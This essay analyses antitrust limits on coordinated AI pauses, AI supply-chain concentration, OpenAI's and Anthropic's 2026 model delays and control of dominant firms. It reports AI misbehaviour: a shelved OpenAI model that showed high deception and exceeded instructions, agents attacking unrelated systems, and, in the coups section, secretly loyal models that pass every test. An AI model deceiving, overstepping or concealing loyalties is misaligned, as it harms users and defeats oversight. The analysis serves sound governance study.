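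If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the antitrust risk is low because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. But a developer that pauses alone may fall behind. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

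In a second design, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and decides when to call a pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, since no developer makes a promise directly to another. But one developer's failed test would still stop a competitor's work, which looks like a joint restriction.

Courts can also infer an agreement from separate dealings with a middleman. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The Supreme Court held that the distributors who complied had conspired, although nobody had shown they spoke to one another. An auditor could reduce the risk of such an inference by pausing only the developer whose model failed, but that developer would then have no assurance that its rivals would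 stop too.

A binding mutual pause gives that assurance but carries the greatest legal risk. In a hypothetical example, two developers agree to pause for a year. Each values the pause at $100 million a month because it makes a disaster less likely. A developer that secretly kept working would gain $300 million a month, after allowing for the extra danger, until its rival found out and the pause collapsed.

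If the rival found out after one month, the cheating company would gain $300 million and lose 11 months of the pause, worth $1.1 billion. If discovery took four months, it would gain $1.2 billion and lose $800 million. Cheating pays if it stays hidden for more than three months. Even if discovery took only a month, cheating would pay once fewer than four months of the pause remained, so a fixed end date makes the agreement less stable.

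Developers would want written commitments, prompt notice of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating before they trusted such a pause. Felstead points out that these features would also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Plaintiffs in an ordinary cartel case have to find evidence of a secret deal, but here they could use the developers' own written agreement. A vague understanding would leave less evidence, but it would also give each developer less reason to rely on the others.

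A developer might not want to be sued even if it expected to win. A promise of leniency from federal officials would not stop state attorneys general or customers from suing, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. If slower progress had cost ten million subscribers $20 each and they won, the companies would owe them $600 million.

### From Anthropic's essays to the White House Accord

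In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. For that to happen, well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic saw little use in pausing alone, which "would change who the front-runner is". Felstead replied that month that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause under current law.

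Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a general slowdown on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, but he did not propose to stop training models.

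Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step of his plan, giving evaluators such as METR the kind of access that employees have. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and governments to seek cooperation with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Officials would have to permit the talks but not join them.

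Anthropic could admit evaluators without anyone's permission, and their presence would shorten the time a company could hide cheating. Limits on the rate of progress are much closer to a binding pause. A waiver that covered only conversations would not protect companies that then agreed on such limits.

Within a day, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right". Altman soon added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. ABC News listed competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President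 Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

On September 18, four paying users filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, as Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They write in the complaint that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their evidence comes almost entirely from press reports and executives' public statements. They want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

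The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, because similar decisions made separately are not enough. Altman's promise to admit evaluators doesn't limit any company's output. His statement about pacing the frontier is closer to evidence of an agreement, but a company can hold that view without promising its rivals anything. Lehane's remark is better evidence of contact between the companies, though they can work together for weeks on safety tests without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate how much better the products would have been without the alleged agreement.

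They do not allege that the companies' fears are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they don't need to, because sincerity is not a defence. They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have a reason not to ask openly for permission.

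Eleven days later, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work.
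- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

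The four layers carry little antitrust risk because none of them limits how fast a company works or what it sells. A failed audit at one company would not stop the others. For the same reason, the Accord does little to help a developer that fears falling behind competitors if it is careful.

If the regular meetings produced an agreement to slow down, Trump's approval of the Accord would probably not protect it from antitrust law. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and tacitly approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity.

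The AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This is a much larger request than permission to talk. The administration called it "moat-digging" because a moat, in business, is a barrier that protects a company from its rivals.

By November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) covers steps Anthropic had taken by itself and proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

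A law of this kind would largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies are not conspiring when they obey a legal requirement. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution, but in June he also thought it the least likely in the near term. Competitors can generally campaign together for such a law without violating the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had lobbied for laws against their trucking rivals.

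### Guidance or an exemption?

Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI developers because he thinks courts are right to distrust agreements between competitors. He wants a narrow mechanism for safety, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), he argued that policymakers already had the tools to reduce companies' fear of liability. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Several submissions asked the agencies to protect joint safety work by AI developers. Felstead suggests that officials should use new guidance to explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason.

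Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also preferred guidance to an antitrust exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them how the law should treat rivals who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Several thought the rule of reason could already handle genuine cooperation on safety. One argued that guidance is easier to amend or withdraw than a law if the technology changes. Another said developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to keep people safe, so the government should regulate AI directly rather than exempt them.

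Guidance would help most with joint testing and common standards. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which officials state whether they intend to challenge a planned agreement. Under a 1984 law, partners in a registered research venture are liable for actual damages rather than triple damages. But that law does not cover most restrictions on the partners' other research, so it would not help much with a pause. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise thinks in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

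Guidance has a serious weakness for a pause, because it sets out what federal officials intend to do but would not stop customers from bringing a case like *Buist*. Only Congress could reliably remove that risk. The experts' preferred approach is therefore enough for much of the first step in Amodei's plan and for common standards, but probably not for limits on the rate of progress.

Congress created a narrow antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let private companies exchange information about cyber threats. It did not permit them to fix prices, divide markets or exchange information about "future competitive planning". A similar law for AI could let developers warn one another about a dangerous capability or an attack on their models. It would not cover a mutual pause, because each developer would need to know about the others' plans.

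Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. If all developers slowed equally, Anthropic would keep its lead.

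Amodei's decision to admit evaluators without waiting for rivals is evidence against a ruse, because they are free to publish findings that could embarrass the company. But motives matter less than the terms of an exemption, because an agreement to slow down can raise profits just as much when it is sincere. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and lasts a year before a better one replaces it. If a pause doubled the model's life, a developer with the same prices and sales would save $500 million a year, and the agreement would not oblige it to spend that money on oversight. A government could test the companies' sincerity by offering an exemption that expired quickly, required officials to attend their discussions and made developers pass the savings on to customers.

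### Outsiders, safety standards and prices

An agreement binds only those who join it. If American developers were 12 months ahead of a foreign rival and halved their speed while it continued at full speed, their lead would last two years, or one year if they paused completely. The rival might take longer to catch up if it depended on copying American models. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, so the size of that lead limits how long American developers could go slowly without foreign cooperation.

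Foreign competition law is another obstacle, because an American waiver would not bind other governments. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, according to Constantin, so it cannot offer an equivalent waiver. Its only comparable guidance on standards agreed between competitors concerns sustainability. Companies that sell in Europe would have to judge for themselves whether a slowdown was legal there, and they could be wrong.

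Developers might try to deal with domestic outsiders by cutting off their supplies. Nvidia signed the Accord alongside several of its large customers. If they agreed that Nvidia should sell chips only to companies that met their safety standard, they could stop a careless newcomer, but also a careful one that threatened their sales. A court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott.

One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. In 1980, a standards association considered a proposal to approve plastic electrical conduit. Opponents had raised a real safety question about toxic fumes in fires, but makers of steel conduit defeated the proposal by paying for new members to attend the annual meeting and vote against it. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest steel conduit maker.

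Cooperation can also slow the development of safeguards. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting it. In the model of travel agencies described earlier, firms that coordinate likewise spend less on safety than firms that compete. An agreement that sets minimum safeguards and leaves each developer free to do more would reduce this danger.

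Talks about safety could affect prices even if nobody discussed prices. A developer that knows its main rival will release nothing for six months has less reason to cut its prices. An independent evaluator could limit this effect by collecting each developer's plans privately and telling the others only whether that developer was keeping to the agreement. But if the developers agreed to a pause, they would still know that no new product was coming, so the pause would weaken price competition however carefully they handled their information.

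Firms that deploy AI face the same law. If the two health insurers from the earlier example agreed that both would keep human reviewers, neither could offer a $585 policy without review. If they defended the agreement by arguing that price competition leads to careless decisions about patients, they would be repeating the engineers' argument. They could more safely agree on what a policy must include to be advertised as "human-reviewed", and leave each insurer free to sell policies without the label. But the automated insurer could then still charge $585, so the reviewing insurer would survive only if enough customers were willing to pay for the label.

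## Do today's AI firms have market power, and how have they used it?

Antitrust law limits what AI firms may agree to do together, so it matters how cautious each can be on its own. Market power would make that caution easier, but AI developers seem to have little of it beyond a lead of a few months over their rivals. The makers of advanced chips have much more. In late 2026, the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model for safety reasons. Both had earlier weakened commitments that applied regardless of what their rivals did.

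### How concentrated is each layer?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of all firms' market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the stages of the AI supply chain on this scale. The figures for models are from July 2026, and the others are for 2025. Akimitsu gives a market share but no index for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. The table shows the square of that share, so the true index is at least that high.

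| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, by use on the OpenRouter platform | 19% (one firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | At least 7,396 | At most 1.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (one firm) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
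| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (one firm) | 10,000 | 1 |

The figure for models probably overstates how competitive the market is. OpenRouter lets customers reach many companies' models through one account, so its users can switch easily. Its data leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and businesses' direct purchases from developers. They also measure use rather than revenue, and a cheap model can be used heavily but bring in little revenue.

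Chinese open models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, and American developers' models for 33%. A hospital that refuses to use Chinese models has fewer suppliers to choose from. If four American developers split such customers' business equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, would be 2,500 for that market.

Counting the frontier models that each organisation released gives an even lower index, about 490 for 2025. But this method counts a little-used model the same as a popular one. If we group the developers by country instead, the index rises above 5,000, because almost all are American or Chinese.

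The cloud figure is based on revenue, which is only a rough guide to who owns the computing power that AI needs. It also includes revenue from ordinary services such as storing company files. The OECD puts the three largest providers' share of the market at 74% in 2023, but that figure comes from a different source, so comparing the two doesn't establish that concentration fell.

The 86% share of accelerators is an analysts' estimate that may leave out chips cloud companies design for their own data centres, and such shares change from quarter to quarter. The OECD estimates that Nvidia, the leading maker, had 90% of a similar market in 2023, so Nvidia has probably been dominant for several years.

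Even an accurate concentration index would not measure market power directly. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, not because competition has weakened. A firm with a small market share can also charge well above its costs if its customers cannot easily replace it.

Market power among suppliers can leave AI developers with less money for oversight. If chips made up half of a developer's costs, a 20% increase in their price would raise its unit cost by 10%. The extra profit would go to the chipmaker, which neither tests the developer's models nor employs an insurer's claims reviewers.

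### Falling prices, short leads and large investments

AI developers compete hard on price. In its June 2026 policy brief, the OECD estimates that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, equivalent to halving every year. The number of developers selling such models rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models from 22 to 453.

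The OECD also tracks which developers offer the best quality available at some price. Their number rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically remains the best at its price for only a few months. The newcomers include specialised AI companies and large technology firms. Because entry is so expensive, the OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it.

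Falling prices do not rule out market power, since costs may fall faster. If a developer cut its price from $10 to $2 while its cost fell from $8 to $0.50, its profit margin would rise from 20% to 75%. There is little evidence on developers' actual margins. In October 2024, INET's *Neural Network Effects* reported that some observers believed the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models. By September 2026, Anthropic had made a profit in two consecutive quarters, according to Karpf. Those profits may not cover earlier losses or the cost of training the next model, so they do not prove that the company earns an economic rent.

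Leads are also short. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. It could delay one model that long and stay ahead, but if it delayed every model, it would lose its lead unless its rivals slowed down too.

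The need for capital suggests that the largest firms do have market power. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest $660 billion in 2026. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) calls computing power the most significant bottleneck, even though the use of open-source models has grown dramatically. A new firm can download a model and sell services based on it, but it needs far more money to train a better one.

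A short lead might also become permanent. INET describes an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the leading developer uses its AI to build the next generation sooner and pulls further ahead. The OECD says that developers may give only selected customers access to their best models. A company that withheld a model from the public for safety reasons, but let its own researchers use it, could strengthen its position while appearing to give something up.

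Developers can also pay for caution with investors' money, without earning profits from market power. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If 100 safety researchers each cost $1 million per year, their annual cost would be $100 million, about 0.1% of the money raised. But investors can stop providing new capital, so their money is a less secure source of funding than revenue from customers who have no alternative supplier.

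### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing and that the company had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

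This is a clear example of human oversight, because people examined a model, found a problem and stopped a product shortly before its launch, even though OpenAI had close competitors. But the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision probably delayed its next flagship by only weeks.

This caution may also have been partly in OpenAI's commercial interest, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and selling it could have lost the company customers. The argument for protecting firms from competition concerns checks that cost a firm more than they bring in, and outsiders can't tell whether this was one of them. A company's own staff can also still use a model that it decides not to sell.

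### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

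Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

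The six-week delay may do little to postpone the danger, though Amodei calls it "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. Its model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so it can keep finding better methods to use when training starts. It may therefore lose six weeks of sales from a new model but only a few days of progress.

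*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate when AI would become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. The table combines its results with Lifland's.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
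| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
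| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |

Waiting repeatedly has a larger effect than postponing one training run, because each wait slows the research that leads to the next model. The effect is still limited, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates are very uncertain, and because they come from a single model of AI progress, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

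In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety research an extra year or two. A 37-day delay is about a tenth of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he likens the new measures to slowing to 85 km/h.

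The commercial sacrifice also depends on which delay one counts. In Gan's model, arriving six weeks later would reduce a developer's odds of beating a given rival by about 10%, while arriving two or three days later would reduce them by less than 1%. A company can therefore appear to make a large commercial sacrifice with little risk to its position in the race, though it still loses some revenue.

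### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the safeguards the company requires for dangerous models. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, because such a release could change the risks the world already faced. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm.

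Anthropic made a larger retreat. Its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Amodei still held a similar view in November, writing that a pause in AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

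We would expect both changes from firms that feel exposed to competition. A monopolist would not need a clause about its rivals' safeguards. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of these companies also wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow it deliberately.

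A developer can make a reasonable argument for refusing to stop alone. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives the example of a developer that thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if that developer leads, but only 60% if a rival does. By its own estimates, stopping alone would make disaster more likely. The argument's weakness is that every developer can believe this about itself. Two companies that each trusted themselves more than the other would both keep going, even if both would be safer at a slower pace.

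Amodei thinks competition can also promote safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has hired chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practice. He says this works best for a leading company, although staying ahead also speeds up the race.

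Market leadership would then be valuable for a different reason than in the insurance example. A leading developer would spread its safeguards to rivals by attracting staff and customers, instead of spending rents on safeguards that its rivals avoid. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but outsiders cannot measure how much without the company's internal forecasts.

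### What can a few cases tell us?

OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a developer with close rivals can still stop a product, so competition has not yet removed all caution among frontier AI developers. The decision does not show that market power caused the caution.

Anthropic's record fits the argument for market power better. It dropped its commitments in February and delayed a model in November. By then it had become profitable, raised a huge sum and, in Karpf's view, overtaken OpenAI. A stronger company may have felt able to take more care. But in those months AI systems also caused several security incidents, critics became louder and politicians proposed new laws, which may also explain the delay. OpenAI held back a model too, although Karpf thought it was losing to Anthropic, which suggests that a company can show restraint without being in the lead.

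Both companies also had reasons to appear careful. OpenAI confirmed its decision the day before it signed the White House Accord. Nolan reports that Anthropic announced its delay after a coalition declared it unsafe and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, before the share sale, when the company was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A reputation for safety could have made the shares more attractive.

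Amodei announced the delay after the sale was complete, so the delay cannot have been a way to raise the price of that offering. But it could still raise the value of shares that the founders and employees owned. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News. Investors may have welcomed the delay, or they may have been reacting to rumours that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and we cannot separate these effects using one day's price. At most, the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost Anthropic much.

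Even the size of the sacrifice is hard to check. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would use the six weeks for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Evaluators inside the company could answer this by comparing its earlier training schedule with how it actually used its computers.

Public cases are also a biased sample, because companies have much more reason to announce that they delayed a model than that they shortened a test to launch on time. A model held back to please investors is still held back, so mixed motives matter mainly for predicting a company's next decision, when delay might hurt the share price.

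### Do strong deploying firms keep human review longer?

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether banks, insurers or hospitals with strong market positions keep human review of AI longer than their rivals do. The OECD brief covers prices, concentration and the use of AI, but does not compare how firms supervise it. According to the brief, security and safety concerns are likely to slow the adoption of AI in some industries. Firms might then keep human review because they distrust the technology, whether or not they have market power.

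The study by He and colleagues covered only one software company, so it can't show whether a stronger firm would have kept more review or a weaker one less. The older evidence is mixed. Protected airlines appear to have overhauled their engines more often than their own costs justified, while railroads cut crews as their finances improved.

Hospitals could provide a useful test, because some are the only one in their area and others have several competitors nearby. Researchers could compare hospitals that use the same AI system to read scans, recording how often doctors examine a scan before seeing the system's result, how long they spend on it and how often they overrule the system. They would have to allow for size, since a large hospital can spread the cost of review over more patients, and for staff shortages, which may be worse where there is only one hospital. They would also need figures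 from before the hospitals adopted the system. Otherwise, a hospital that had always employed more doctors could look as if its market power had protected those doctors.

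## Who holds control when a few dominant firms keep human oversight?

A dominant firm can keep people in charge of its AI and still answer to almost nobody outside the firm. Suppose the head of a dominant insurer orders the people who review its AI's recommendations to reject every claim for an expensive treatment, whatever the AI recommends. The reviewers have the information, time and authority to overrule the AI, so human oversight is intact. But policyholders may never learn of the order, and if new firms can't enter the market, they have few other insurers to turn to.

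Oversight by a few people gives the public control only if the public can find out what the overseers do and can overrule or replace them. Customers do this by leaving, employees by refusing to cooperate, and citizens through elections, courts and regulators. Protection from competition makes it harder for customers to leave, and AI could also weaken the power of employees and citizens over the overseers.

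### Fewer people who can refuse

Companies sometimes change their plans because their employees will not cooperate. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse military drone footage. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

Employees can also defeat the people meant to oversee a company. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

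That changes if AI does the staff's work. Suppose an abuse of power requires 200 employees to know about it, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 98%. If only ten people need to know, the chance falls to 18%. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) discusses "pyramid replacement", in which firms automate junior jobs first and work upwards. The last people left would be senior managers, who have the most to lose by refusing an order.

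### Rents and dependent governments

In the invented insurance market, customers pay $640 for a policy that would cost $585 with free entry. Across two million policies, the extra $55 adds up to $110 million a year. The reviewers cost $15 million, and the two insurers keep the other $95 million as rents. So for every dollar customers pay for oversight, they pay more than six dollars that the insurers can spend as they like, including on lobbying to keep new firms out.

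AI companies and their investors spend heavily on politics. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. Much of that money came from investors, so political spending does not require market power. But the extra profits from market power would make such spending easier to sustain, and a firm that owes its profits to a legal privilege has more reason to spend.

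Governments may also come to depend on the firms they regulate. If a country's tax office used one developer's model to assess taxes and needed two years to switch to another, the developer could resist new rules by hinting that it might withdraw. Something similar happened in 2022, when Ukraine's armed forces relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. They asked for coverage around Crimea so that they could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and no voter in Ukraine or the United States could overrule him.

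Drago and Laine (2025) take this reasoning further in *The Intelligence Curse*. The title alludes to the resource curse, the tendency of governments funded by oil to neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Drago and Laine argue that if AI produced most of a country's wealth, powerful organisations such as states and companies would no longer need ordinary people in the economy, and so would have less reason to invest in them. This is close to the gradual disempowerment argument, with more emphasis on who gains. People could still vote, but a government elected to restrain the AI companies would depend on them for revenue, just as the previous government did.

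The comparison with oil also gives some reason for hope. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy that spends generously on its people. Its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, which suggests that rules adopted while workers still have bargaining power could last longer than rules proposed after workers have lost it.

### Loyal systems and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, describes how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Coups have always needed many people, because soldiers must obey and officials must keep working. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could remove that need, and each can also operate inside a company or ministry without anyone attempting a coup.

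The head of an organisation could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the head. A chief executive whose legal, accounting and security departments consisted of such systems would face no objections from those departments. Human oversight would be complete by the usual definition, because one person could check, correct and stop everything the AI did. Davidson and colleagues want developers to have rules against such misuse. Developers could also train their models to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious employee would, but whoever controls the training can remove the refusal.

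The leaders of an AI project could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them while still passing every test its buyers ran. If the same developer supplied banks, courts and the army, one secretly loyal model would reach all of them. The danger therefore grows with a developer's market share, and Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

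There is no public evidence that a developer has done this on purpose. A milder case shows how a model can come to favour its owner without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on contentious subjects. xAI said the model had tried to work out what the company might think, and it changed the model's instructions. Users could see those searches, but they might see no sign of the same preference in a model that had learned it in training.

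Exclusive access is the hardest of the three to reconcile with caution. A developer that tests a model for six months before release has sole use of it during that time. The developer's leaders could use the model to plan their business strategy, influence officials or find weaknesses in other people's computers. Longer testing makes the release safer but also prolongs the developer's advantage. Giving outside evaluators and some government agencies early access would reduce the imbalance, although the agencies could abuse that access too.

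### Who can remove whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic, which became a listed company on November 19, 2026, divides control between a trust and its founders in an unusual way. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust is meant to be an independent body of people with no financial stake in the company. A company jointly owned by the seven founders holds the other share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. On a full board, the trust chooses four directors and the founders three.

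Public investors share the other 49.9% of the vote, however many shares they buy. Amazon and Google hold shares that normally have no vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote follows the public's. The founders lose that share once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Founder control is common, since 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, but the trust is rarer.

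This arrangement prevents a takeover by someone who could make more money without human oversight, which is one way even a protected firm can lose it. Nobody can buy Anthropic on the stock market against the founders' wishes. Its status as a public benefit corporation also helps, because its directors may weigh the public's interests against shareholders' profits. But the barrier to a takeover also protects the founders if they become careless or abuse their position. In Delaware, where the company is registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to the public, not outsiders harmed by a decision.

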